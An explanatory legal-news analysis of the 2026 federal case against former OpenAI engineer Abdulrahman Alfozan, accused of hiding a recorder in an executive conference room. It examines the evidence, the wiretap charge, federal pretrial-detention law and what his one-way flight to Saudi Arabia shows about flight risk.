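# Abdulrahman Alfozan's one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, his pretrial detention and his lawyers' defense

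## The charge, the arrest and the people in the case

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi software engineer. He worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from July 2025 until October 9, 2026, when FBI agents arrested him and the company dismissed him. Federal prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the case.

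Most of the argument in court so far has been about whether Alfozan should wait for his trial in jail. He was 35 when agents arrested him and had lived in the United States since 2011, but he held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after the arrest. A judge kept him in jail in October but in November allowed his release on a $1 million bond, a promise to pay that sum if he fails to appear. Prosecutors have asked a judge to order him back into custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

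### Alfozan's career before the arrest

Alfozan came to the United States to study computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then interned at SAP and Microsoft and spent five years at Meta, according to Fortune's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). Accounts differ slightly on what he did next. Forlini writes that he founded a start-up. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), reported that he joined one that had gone through Y Combinator, a training and investment program for new companies. Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, uses Alfozan's LinkedIn profile and lists an employer called Nash and a second university, the University of California, Berkeley.

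He became a lawful permanent resident in September 2020, which let him live and work in the country indefinitely while remaining a Saudi citizen. In February 2025 a Saudi venture capital firm, RAED Ventures, announced him as one of its roughly 20 venture partners, according to 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Fortune profile. OpenAI says he started there in July 2025, but his LinkedIn profile lists September. The company did not explain the discrepancy to Fortune or say whether it had allowed him to hold an outside investment role. In his own profiles, he describes himself as an engineering lead on OpenAI's "Agents Platform". Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

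Both sides in the bail dispute draw on Alfozan's biography, which includes fifteen years of study, work and family life in the United States and a professional tie to Saudi Arabia that began only a few months before he joined OpenAI.

### From the recorder to the arrest

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*) that the recorder was installed around September 28, 2026, and that its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches the company's offices for listening devices, found it on September 30 while sweeping the conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room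 often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), said the company's AI models helped it understand the device and work out that "a specific employee had planted it a few days earlier". The spokesperson did not explain how the models helped identify the employee. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI.

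Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest. OpenAI told Fortune that it had agreed with the FBI on when to dismiss Alfozan, to avoid disturbing the investigation. In the meantime it put him on leave, suspended his network access, restricted where he could go in the office and took back his company equipment. On October 5, the FBI alleges, he walked into the same conference room and looked behind the television. Forlini treats this as a continued breakdown in security. That may be right, although OpenAI was at least prepared for someone to return, because it had by then put a camera in the room, as the Associated Press reported in the ABC News story.

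Forlini gives no date for the leave, and it is hard to tell whether it began before or after October 5. The timing affects how one interprets Alfozan's travel plans, because a person whose employer has just taken away his laptop and network access has reason to think that something is wrong.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on Friday, October 9. The Justice Department announced the case on Tuesday, October 13, when the court unsealed the criminal complaint, an FBI agent's sworn statement of the first accusation.

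### The evidence in the complaint

The conference room had no camera at the time, so nobody filmed the recorder being placed there. The FBI has September footage from elsewhere in the office that shows Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Footage from October 5 allegedly shows him checking the exact spot where the recorder had been. On or about the same day, according to the complaint, he left a bag unattended in a different room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder similar to the first.

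The rest of the evidence consists of typed questions. Investigators say that Alfozan used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars and about where "leadership and exec" meetings took place. BBC News dated these questions from August 17 to September 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). A new employee might ask some of them innocently, but a second set is harder to explain as innocent. Between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse allegedly asked about building, installing and disguising a recording device, and the questions of September 27 and 28 included identifying details of the device that OpenAI later found. If those dates hold up, whoever typed the questions knew particulars of the recorder two or three days before the sweep.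 The dates do not show who that was. The FBI ties the account to Alfozan through identifiers that it shared with his chatbot account, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, noted that the Justice Department had announced no charge against the spouse.

The complaint presents a fairly strong circumstantial case, but it is only the prosecution's summary. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the defense would investigate what had happened and "who was responsible", so the defense could still argue that someone else did it. The FBI agent did not say in the complaint what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

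### One charge, and two that prosecutors did not bring

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one offense, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The charge falls under section 2511(1)(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code, part of the federal wiretapping law of 1968. The maximum penalty is a $250,000 fine and five years in prison, followed by three years of court-supervised release.

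The wording of the offense explains some of what the FBI stressed. "Endeavoring" covers an attempt, so prosecutors do not have to show that the recorder captured a usable conversation, which helps them because its contents are encrypted. They also do not have to show that anyone passed a recording on. An "oral communication" in this law means speech by people who reasonably expect that no device is picking it up, and a closed executive meeting easily fits that description. Federal law generally lets a person record a conversation in which he is taking part. Alfozan's lack of authority to attend the meetings therefore matters, because it helps rule out the idea that he was recording his own discussions.

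Senior officials described the case in much broader terms on the day they announced it. FBI Director Kash Patel spoke of protecting American "SI", or superintelligence, as a counterintelligence priority. Craig Missakian, the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California (the chief federal prosecutor for the San Francisco area), called it "a matter of national security" and referred to people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint". But he did not charge Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of a foreign government. As Bot Mutiny pointed out, his office alleged no involvement by any government in its October 13 announcement.

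Federal prosecutors in the same district have brought both kinds of charge against other technology workers. A grand jury indicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft over a plan to take the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In an earlier case, prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees and a third man of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by giving its officials information about Twitter users, according to the department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. Both offenses carry up to ten years in prison per count, twice what Alfozan faces.

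His lawyers have emphasized this difference from the start. Pernik told Forlini that his client stood accused under "a general federal recording statute" and asked the public not to draw conclusions from his national origin. At that point neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that Alfozan had leaked anything. OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. By November the defense was arguing that prosecutors had made no progress on the wider theories. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted to finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia as an unregistered foreign agent. That is the defense's account of the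 admission, and prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over. They could still add charges, but for now the sentence Alfozan might be fleeing is at most five years.

### The first court appearance

Alfozan first appeared in federal court in San Francisco on October 13, the first working day after the Columbus Day weekend. At an initial appearance, the judge tells the defendant the accusation, explains the right to a lawyer and deals with custody for the time being. Alfozan stayed in federal custody, and the court set a detention hearing for October 19, when a judge would decide whether he could be released under any conditions. On October 13, reporters could not immediately establish whether he had a lawyer. By the next day Pernik was giving interviews, though he warned that his information was still "limited".

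Alfozan entered no plea on October 13 because federal defendants do not plead to a complaint. A complaint sets out facts sworn to by an agent, and to support an arrest, a judge needs to find only that those facts amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Before a felony trial, the Constitution also requires an indictment, unless the defendant gives up the right to one. An indictment is a formal charge approved by at least 12 members of a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in private and normally hear only from the prosecution. A grand jury has since indicted Alfozan, and he pleaded not guilty to the indictment.

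The step from complaint to indictment says less about the strength of the evidence than it may seem to, because the grand jury applies the same standard of probable cause and the defense has no right to present its case there. At trial the government must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, without Alfozan having to prove anything. He is presumed innocent unless a jury convicts him or he pleads guilty. Pretrial detention is therefore awkward for a court to order, since it jails someone the law still treats as innocent.

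### The lawyers and the judge

Pernik spoke for Alfozan in the days after the arrest. He called the allegations "wholly out of character" and, when first asked about the plane ticket, described it as "prepaid". By November another lawyer, David Rizk, was acting for the defense, and he filed the motion that led to the release order. For the prosecution, Missakian's office has assigned the case to its National Security, Cyber and Special Prosecutions Section.

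Magistrate Judge Alex G. Tse made both the October and the November bail decisions. Some reports, including Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), wrongly call him a "US District Judge". The president nominates district judges and the Senate confirms them. They serve for life and preside over felony trials. The district court appoints magistrate judges to renewable eight-year terms, and they handle much of the early work in a criminal case, including bail. Either side can ask a district judge to consider a magistrate judge's bail order afresh, so Tse's rulings on whether Alfozan would wait for trial at home or in jail were not necessarily final.

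## How a federal judge decides whether to hold a defendant before trial

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 governs pretrial detention in federal courts, and its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). A judge must release the defendant on a promise to return, or on a bond with no money deposited, unless that would fail to "reasonably assure" his appearance or would endanger someone. In that case, the judge must impose the least restrictive set of conditions that will work. Detention is lawful only when no set of conditions would be enough. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, explained in *United States v. Maull* (1985) that a judge must consider these options in order, and so cannot start with detention and require the defendant to argue for release.

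### Whether prosecutors may ask for detention

Prosecutors can seek detention only in certain cases. The charge alone allows them to ask for a detention hearing if it is a crime of violence, sex trafficking, one of the gravest terrorism or drug offenses, or any crime punishable by death or life in prison. The same is true of felonies that involve a child victim or a dangerous weapon, and felonies by people with two earlier convictions for crimes of these kinds. Secretly recording a conversation, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, is not on the list, and nothing reported about Alfozan's past suggests that he has two such convictions.

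Prosecutors may still ask for a hearing, whatever the charge, if the case involves a "serious risk" that the defendant will flee, obstruct justice, or threaten a witness or juror. A federal court in northern Illinois, in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), treated this as a requirement that the government must meet before any detention hearing, and noted that the Act does not define "serious".

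Prosecutors cannot use this route based only on danger to the public. Despite Missakian's concern about national security, his office therefore still had to show a serious risk of flight or obstruction.

For some charges, including serious drug crimes, the judge must presume that no release conditions will be enough, and the defendant has to rebut that presumption. Wiretapping is not one of those charges. Judges also have a separate power to hold certain noncitizens for up to ten working days while immigration officials decide whether to take them into custody, but it does not cover lawful permanent residents such as Alfozan.

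The detention hearing normally takes place at the defendant's first appearance. The defense can postpone it by up to five working days and the prosecution by up to three, or longer if there is a special reason. The defendant has a right to a lawyer, and he may testify, call witnesses and question those who appear. The trial rules on evidence do not apply, and either side's lawyer may describe what the evidence would show instead of presenting it, so the judge may decide without hearing any witnesses whether the defendant planned to flee.

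### How much the government must prove

A judge who jails a defendant as dangerous needs "clear and convincing evidence" of the danger, a demanding standard but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Congress set no standard for flight risk. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, set one soon after the Act passed. In *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), Judge Anthony Kennedy held that the government needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning proof that something is more likely true than not.

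Amir Motamedi's position was close to Alfozan's in several ways. He was a 27-year-old Iranian citizen and permanent resident of the United States who had lived in the Los Angeles area since 1976. Prosecutors accused him of exporting controlled items without a license, and a magistrate found that he was in effect buying for the Iranian government. He was first released on a $400,000 bond. About six weeks later, a grand jury indicted him on 15 counts. He came to court voluntarily, and prosecutors asked the magistrate to jail him. She did, and a district judge agreed. The Ninth Circuit reversed and ordered his release on a bond increased to $750,000, with his parents' home as security.

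Kennedy reached the lower standard by comparing parts of the statute. Congress had written "clear and convincing" into the rule on danger and left it out of the rule on flight. It had applied the higher standard to both risks for convicted defendants seeking bail during an appeal, so it evidently knew how to require that standard for flight. He also thought danger was easier to document, since police reports and past convictions can show a history of violence, while courts seldom have comparable records about flight.

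Judge Robert Boochever agreed that Motamedi should go free but would have required clear and convincing evidence. He argued that jailing an unconvicted person on a bare preponderance of the evidence raised serious constitutional problems, and that judges should read a statute to avoid such problems where they fairly can. He also pointed out that judges weigh the same factors for danger and for flight, so those factors could hardly imply a weaker standard for flight alone. Boochever's concern about liberty is strong, but Kennedy's reading is the law in San Francisco.

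Under the preponderance standard, prosecutors have to show that, more likely than not, no available conditions would reasonably assure the defendant's appearance. A judge might put the chance of flight well below half and still find it too high, and neither the Act nor Kennedy gave a number. When Tse found a "significant" risk in October that Alfozan would not appear, as Al-Monitor reported, he did not have to find that flight was probable.

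The difference between the two standards of proof can decide a case. In *United States v. Townsend* (Noonan, 1990), prosecutors accused three foreign businessmen of sending advanced computers to the Soviet Union. The trial judge found that Soviet possession of the equipment would threaten national security, but she did not find clear and convincing proof that the men were a present danger to the community. She held them as flight risks, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision.

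### What nationality and evidence of guilt can show

In judging the risk, the court considers the nature of the offense, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and characteristics, and any danger that his release would pose. History and characteristics include family, work, money, length of residence, past conduct and any record of appearing in court. Citizenship is not a listed factor. In *USA v. Jose Diaz-Hernandez* (2019), the Ninth Circuit said that immigration status is not listed either, and repeated that a judge may consider foreign nationality but may not treat it as decisive.

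That limit comes from *Motamedi*. The district judge was most persuaded by the claim that Motamedi, as an Iranian and an alleged agent of Iran, could return to Iran "with impunity". Motamedi answered that his family had fled after the fall of the Shah and lost all its property. Kennedy found strong arguments on both sides and concluded that nationality favored neither. The remaining factors mostly favored Motamedi, who had about 85 relatives in the area, including his wife and parents, had applied for citizenship and had no criminal record.

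Noonan applied the same principles in *Townsend* and reached the opposite result. The three defendants lived in India, Australia and Canada. Noonan found that two of them had no ties to the United States, and the only tie he weighed for the third was a sister-in-law in Chicago. He explained that a judge should consider how long a foreign defendant has lived in the country, whether he has worked or owned property there, and whether he has relatives who are citizens or residents. Ties anywhere in the country count, even if they are far from the court. Noonan also gave the men some credit for their roots and reputations at home, because a foreigner who could not cite them would start at a disadvantage.

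But Noonan thought that a country eager enough to obtain the computers illegally would shelter anyone who fled prosecution for supplying them. Alfozan's long residence and career in the United States make him much more like Motamedi than like these three men. Prosecutors can still use *Townsend* against him on one point, the possibility of help from a foreign government.

Nationality can carry more weight when combined with other facts. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the detention of a woman whose trial judge had considered her Mexican nationality along with a fraud conviction, an illegal entry and a later illegal return.

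Kennedy called the weight of the evidence the least important factor. The Act does not allow a judge to decide before trial that the defendant is guilty, and if a strong case were enough to justify jail, detention would become punishment without a conviction. The evidence matters only for what it suggests about how the defendant will behave. Noonan reasoned that the seized documents and recorded calls were strong enough for the men to believe a jury might convict them, which gave them a reason to leave. A long potential sentence can also give a defendant a reason to flee. Two of the men in Noonan's case faced up to 70 years and the third up to 35. Motamedi could have received 33 years if a judge had imposed every maximum consecutively, while Alfozan faced up to five.

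The rule that ranks the evidence last has weaker legal support than its frequent repetition suggests. The Act lists the factors without ranking them. Kennedy took the rule from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Honeyman* (1972), decided twelve years before the Act, and the judge in a later case, *United States v. Ward*, pointed out that Kennedy cited nothing else for it. Noonan nevertheless restated the rule in 1990, and trial judges in the Ninth Circuit have to follow it.

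Kennedy also wrote that courts should deny release only in rare circumstances and should resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. He kept the amount of proof separate from the question of which reasons are good enough to deny bail, so this principle does not raise the government's standard of proof. It matters most when the facts are reasonably clear but the judge is unsure whether they make jail necessary. Kennedy wrote that *Motamedi* had become a close case, and the government lost it.

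### Being able to flee and intending to

Judges need some evidence that a defendant both can flee and intends to, although the Act does not set these out as separate elements. A foreign passport, savings and relatives abroad make a defendant able to flee, but they are little evidence that he means to. If ability were enough, judges could jail almost any foreign professional charged with a felony, and nationality would become decisive in practice. Intention alone is also a weak ground, because ordinary release conditions can probably keep a defendant within the court's reach if he has no passport, money or place to go.

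The Ninth Circuit came closest to making intention a requirement in *United States v. Ernesto Santos-Flores* (2015). Immigration officials had asked to take custody of the defendant, and the trial judge treated the possibility that they would deport him before trial as a reason to detain him. The appeals court held that this was an error because the risk of nonappearance must involve "an element of volition", meaning the defendant's own choice. It upheld his detention on other grounds. In *United States v. Ailon-Ailon* (2017), the Tenth Circuit likewise held that a risk of involuntary removal is not a serious risk that a person will flee. Both cases concerned deportation, and neither court said how much proof of intention a judge needs when a defendant might leave by plane.

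In practice, judges infer intention from circumstances. Motamedi had known about the investigation since January 1984 and stayed, and Noonan later listed this among the reasons for Motamedi's release. In *Townsend*, Noonan relied on the men's motive and opportunity to flee. They faced long possible sentences, had a likely refuge and access to large sums of money, and had almost nothing to keep them in the United States. He cited no ticket or other preparation for escape. A court can thus uphold detention without direct evidence of a plan, but only if the other facts are strong.

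Prosecutors made this kind of argument in their November motion against Alfozan's release, quoted by KQED, when they called his Saudi connections an "incentive" to abandon the United States. An incentive is a reason to suspect that a defendant intends to leave, but it is weaker evidence than a step toward leaving. How much it should count depends on what would keep the defendant in the country.

### Whether conditions would be enough

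Even when a defendant poses a serious risk of flight, the judge must consider whether conditions of release could reduce it. The Act lets a judge limit travel, impose a curfew, require regular reports to an agency or put the defendant in the care of a responsible person. The judge can also require the defendant, or sureties who promise to pay if he flees, to put up money or property, and can impose any other condition that is reasonably necessary. The "reasonably assure" standard does not require a guarantee, which no condition could give.

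Noonan was skeptical of two offers defendants commonly make. One of the *Townsend* defendants, an Indian businessman named Shiv Mohan, volunteered to wear an electronic monitor, but Noonan observed that a person might be gone before anyone could act on the alarm. All three men had signed waivers of extradition, agreeing in advance not to fight their return. The waivers covered only the countries where they lived, so they would not help if the men fled to the country that had wanted the computers.

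A bond works because losing it would hurt the defendant or people he cares about, so the amount matters less than who would lose it. Mohan earned $60,000 a year, yet within days of his arrest a Swiss friend had borrowed $1 million for his bail. Noonan gave the offer little weight because the friend would have borne the loss and Mohan could not have repaid him. In another case the court doubted even a bond from the defendant's parents, because there was reason to believe he was not close to them. If a prosecutor asks, a judge must look into the source of the property offered for a bond, and must refuse the property if its source makes it a poor assurance that the defendant will return to court. According to KQED, Tse cited a Saudi government offer of "possibly limitless" money for Alfozan. Mohan's case shows why such an offer might count for little, or even against him.

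The Act forbids a judge to set a financial condition that results in detention, but a poorer defendant can still be held when he cannot pay his bond. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Fidler* (2005) allows this if the judge has found that the amount is necessary to assure the defendant's appearance or public safety, and is not holding him solely because he cannot pay. In Diaz-Hernandez's case, according to a summary headed *United States v. Jose Diaz*, the trial judge thought that a $100,000 bond would bring him back to court, but Diaz-Hernandez had not shown that he could post one. The appeals court allowed the judge to detain him and to reconsider if he later proved that he could.

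### How a decision can change

Either side can challenge a bail ruling in two ways. One is to ask for a new hearing under a rule Congress added in 1986. A judge may reopen the hearing at any time before trial if the side asking has information that it did not know at the first hearing and that has a "material bearing" on whether release conditions could be enough. Information that side already knew does not qualify, even if it is new to the judge.

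A change in the prosecution's case can meet the test. In 2001 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, told a jailed defendant in a heroin case that he could renew his request for bail if he persuaded the trial court to exclude his statements to the authorities. Stronger government evidence can likewise lead a judge to reconsider a defendant's release. But a new development does not always alter the risk. Prosecutors in *Motamedi* argued that the extra charges in the indictment gave him a new reason to flee. Kennedy disagreed, because Motamedi had known since his arrest that the charges were coming and had not fled. A judge may also change a released defendant's conditions at any time without sending him back to jail.

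The other way is to go to a different judge. The U.S. Code's *18 USC 3145* lets prosecutors ask the district court to revoke a magistrate judge's release order or tighten its conditions, and the court must decide promptly. The prosecutors made such a request in their motion of November 25, which put Tse's second ruling before a district judge. A defendant can likewise challenge a detention order.

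The district judge owes the magistrate's ruling no deference. Judge William Canby settled this for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Koenig* (1990), a drug and tax case from the same San Francisco court. A district judge had upheld Richard Koenig's detention after asking only whether the magistrates had made a clear error. Canby held that a district judge must examine the evidence and reach an independent conclusion. He reasoned that magistrates make bail decisions quickly at the start of a case, and that the Act provides for a motion rather than an appeal to the district court, which can hear witnesses and find facts itself. The district judge need not start over, and may work from the earlier record, adopt findings that seem right and take more evidence if it would help. Koenig still stayed in jail, because the district judge had added that she would have made the same findings herself.

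Courts review release orders, like the one Alfozan's prosecutors are challenging, the same way they review detention orders like Koenig's. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2018) followed Canby in reviewing a magistrate judge's release order. In *United States v. Lam*, a federal court in Washington, D.C., noted that every other appeals court to decide the question had called for fresh review of release orders, then revoked one. The court in *Maull* gave a practical reason for fresh review, noting that a magistrate judge must explain a detention order in writing but not a release order, so the next judge may have few findings to defer to.

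The government still bears the burden of proof in a fresh review. If the losing side then appeals to the Ninth Circuit, the review is narrower. Kennedy held that the appeals court must accept the district judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but may decide for itself whether those facts justify jail.

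## The one-way ticket and the "prepaid" reply

Alfozan had a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul for October 12, and his wife and infant son were to travel with him. Buying the ticket is the clearest thing he did that looks like a step toward leaving, and such a step counts for more than an incentive to leave. How much more depends on when and why he bought it and whether he meant to return.

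### What prosecutors said about the flight

Prosecutors first used the ticket to keep the case secret. They cited the October 12 flight when they asked a judge to seal the complaint and the arrest warrant, according to WRGA's *Ex-OpenAI engineer charged with planting recording device had one-way flight booked* (2026), a Fox News story on a Georgia radio station's website. They argued that Alfozan might flee if the case became public, and wrote that disclosure "might jeopardize the defendant's arrest." This is a modest argument, since a man who already has a plane ticket can leave easily once he hears of a warrant, whatever his reason for buying it.

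The complaint also suggested that Alfozan might have been planning to use the trip to "flee" the United States, Forlini reported. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the trip included a stop in Istanbul and that the FBI had listed Alfozan, his wife and a family member it did not name as the travelers. As of October 14, neither the booking date nor the reason for the trip was publicly known.

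Prosecutors used firmer language in the detention memo they filed on October 18, which asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. They wrote that he had been "mere days" away from absconding, according to the Associated Press report *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). They also said he was due to travel on parental leave with a ticket that had no set return date, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Prosecutors added that investigators had found a note of his headed "Riyadh tasks", listing things to arrange in the Saudi capital, and that Alfozan's wife and son left the day after his arrest on new tickets a Saudi military official had paid for.

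The prosecutors' own memo mentioned parental leave, which partly helped the defense because it gave Alfozan, a new father, an ordinary reason to travel in October. The prosecutors' argument was about what would have happened after he left, because nothing in the booking committed him to return.

By the defense's account, Alfozan bought the ticket at least 26 days before agents arrested him. Some coverage made the purchase look more suspicious than it was. The WRGA story opens by reporting that he "had a one-way flight booked to Saudi Arabia days before" he entered custody, which a reader could easily take to mean that he bought the ticket in those last days. The next sentence makes clear that October 12 was the date of the flight. The phrase "mere days" in the detention memo likewise refers to the time between the arrest and the departure.

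### "Prepaid", and then paternity leave

The defense first replied on October 14, when Pernik told Forlini that the flight was "prepaid" and that his client was "surprised by the search and arrest".

The "prepaid" reply did not establish who had paid for the ticket or when. Passengers pay for almost every airline ticket before they fly, so a ticket bought on October 8 would also have been prepaid. However, Pernik had only just begun speaking for Alfozan and may not yet have seen the booking.

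The defense gave much more detail in its October 16 request for release. Alfozan's lawyers wrote that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before prosecutors say he installed the recorder, and that the couple planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son, a US citizen. The US Department of Justice dates the installation to about September 28, so by the lawyers' account he had bought the tickets by about September 13.

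This is one side's account, but it would be easy to check, since an airline receipt shows when a passenger paid. Alfozan's lawyers had gone through his email and counted his past bookings, so they had presumably found the confirmation for this one. In Ortutay and Marcelo's report, prosecutors answered the defense by pointing to the replacement tickets for his wife and son, and did not dispute the purchase date.

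### What the dates rule out

If the defense's date is right, events ran in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| August 17 | First alleged question to OpenAI's productivity tool about rooms and meetings | BBC News |
| September 13 or earlier | Purchase of the one-way tickets | Defense |
| September 13 | Last edit to the "Riyadh tasks" note | Prosecutors |
| September 16 | Last alleged question to the productivity tool | BBC News |
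| September 24–30 | Prompts about building and disguising a recorder, from an account linked to Alfozan's wife | FBI |
| September 28 | Alleged installation of the recorder | FBI |
| September 30 | Discovery of the recorder | OpenAI |
| October 5 | Alfozan allegedly looks behind the television; security staff find a second recorder in his bag | FBI |
| October 6 | Alfozan collects the bag and reports items missing | FBI |
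| October 9 | Arrest | Justice Department |
| October 12 | Scheduled flight | FBI |

If Alfozan bought the ticket by September 13, as the defense says, he cannot have been reacting to the discovery on September 30 or to anything OpenAI or the FBI did afterward. The simplest version of the flight theory, that he realized the company was on to him and bought a ticket home, is therefore wrong unless the defense has misstated the date.

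The purchase could still fit a plan to record first and leave afterward, so it matters when the alleged research began. Prosecutors placed the questions about buildings, rooms and calendars before September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), but that date alone does not show whether they came before the purchase. The BBC's dates are more useful, and other accounts support them. Gioino puts the questions about six weeks before the chatbot prompts, which also points to mid-August, and Forlini describes more than a month of alleged planning.

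The first question thus came 27 days before the latest date on which Alfozan could have bought the tickets. He had most probably started asking about rooms before he paid for the flight. The order is not certain, because "more than two weeks" sets no earliest date and he could have bought the tickets in July. A July purchase seems unlikely, though, because with a July receipt his lawyers would have had strong reason to say that he bought the tickets before any of the alleged research.

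Whether that is damaging depends on why he was asking. He allegedly asked which rooms held six or more people and where "external partners" would usually meet. If he was looking for a place to hide a recorder, he bought the one-way ticket in the middle of his preparations. If he was only learning his way around the company, the first sign of any plan to record is in the prompts that began on September 24, at least 11 days after he bought the ticket.

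The work on the recorder is only loosely consistent with a long-planned escape. Someone compiled its firmware, the software that runs the device, on September 28, the same day Alfozan allegedly installed it. That left two weeks of recording before the flight. Someone who had decided by early September to leave on October 12, and wanted to take secrets with him, might have started building sooner, but two weeks is enough time to record several executive meetings. The prompts also included requests for "live listening" and a way to download recordings, although it is unclear whether either feature would have worked from another country.

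Another possibility that fits every date is that Alfozan booked a real family visit and decided only later to make recordings. The purchase date would then be good evidence of what he intended in early September, but not of what he intended in October. Someone who had hidden the recorder and then found it gone would have had a new reason to stay away, and would already have had a ticket with an innocent explanation.

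I think this is the prosecutors' best answer to the purchase date, since they would not have to prove that he planned an escape in advance.

 It does assume that he planted the recorder, however, and *Motamedi* ranks the evidence of guilt last.

### Whether the arrest could have surprised him

Pernik's other claim, that the search and arrest surprised his client, depends mostly on what happened in the four days before the arrest. According to Gioino's account, the complaint alleges that Alfozan looked behind the television at 1:20 p.m. on October 5 and that security staff kept the second recording board when they searched his bag. He told the company that he had lost the bag and picked it up from the lost and found at about noon on October 6.

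He then sent a written message listing the items he called "stolen": a credit card, about $500 in cash, two AirPods, a headphone, sunglasses and a power bank. He did not list the recording board.

If Alfozan had hidden the first recorder, he knew by the afternoon of October 5 that somebody had taken it. Once he had the bag back, he could also see that the second board was missing. Leaving it off the list would then make sense, because asking for it would have meant admitting that it was his. If he was innocent, the empty space behind the television would have meant nothing to him. His complaint to the company about the bag fits this explanation better, since it would be odd for someone who feared what was in the bag to complain about it. The board is a small commercial product that an engineer might well own for a hobby, but an innocent owner would probably have listed it with the AirPods,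 unless he had not noticed that it was gone.

The leave that OpenAI imposed before the arrest was a plainer warning that the company suspected him of something.

Pernik's statement could still be true. He said that the search and the arrest were a surprise, and a person can expect to lose his job without expecting FBI agents with a warrant. Prosecutors had asked for the seal so that Alfozan would not know about the warrant. But the statement is a lawyer's description of his client's feelings and does not establish that Alfozan was unaware of any inquiry.

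His actions in those four days are better evidence than his feelings. He had savings and could have bought a seat on an earlier flight on the evening of October 5, but press accounts of the government's filings describe no attempt to do so. Alfozan can claim some of the credit that Motamedi earned by staying in the country while under investigation, but only a little, because he already had a flight for the following Monday and changing it might have drawn attention.

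### What a one-way fare shows

The defense argued that Alfozan habitually bought one-way tickets. His lawyers counted 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021 and found that 96 of them, or 70%, were one-way, according to Slashdot's summary of the October 16 filing. They said he did this because meetings in his work often moved at the last minute.

The figure weakens the ticket as evidence that Alfozan was leaving for good. Suppose a person who never means to return always buys a one-way ticket, and Alfozan bought one 70% of the time even when he did mean to return. A one-way ticket would then be only about 1.4 times as likely if he was leaving for good as if he meant to come back. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance he was leaving for good before hearing about the ticket should raise that to about 26%.

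But the count overstates how often he traveled on one-way tickets, because a traveler who flies out on one and back on another makes two one-way bookings for one trip. If all 96 one-way bookings were halves of such trips, they would add up to 48 journeys. If the other 42 bookings were ordinary round trips, he used one-way tickets for 53% of his journeys, and the same 20% would rise to about 32%.

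A bigger weakness is that the 138 bookings probably include many short business trips, and the explanation about meetings has little to do with taking a baby to Saudi Arabia for two months. His bookings for earlier family visits to the kingdom would be more relevant. If he had bought one-way tickets for only a fifth of those visits, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 56%. If he had always bought one-way tickets for them, the missing return leg would mean almost nothing. His lawyers could have strengthened the argument considerably by counting those trips separately.

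New parents also have reasons to leave a return date open, since a baby's health or a grandparent's help can change the plan. An open date is compatible with a two-month stay, but it is not evidence that the stay would have ended by then.

### Whether he planned to return

A return booking or an OpenAI record approving the leave and giving its end date could have supplied that evidence. Press accounts of the October filings mention neither. Prosecutors described the trip as parental leave, which suggests that OpenAI knew about it, and an approved leave would at least show that the company expected him back in December. Their absence from these accounts counts somewhat against the defense, which was best placed to provide such documents, although the government must still prove that he is a flight risk.

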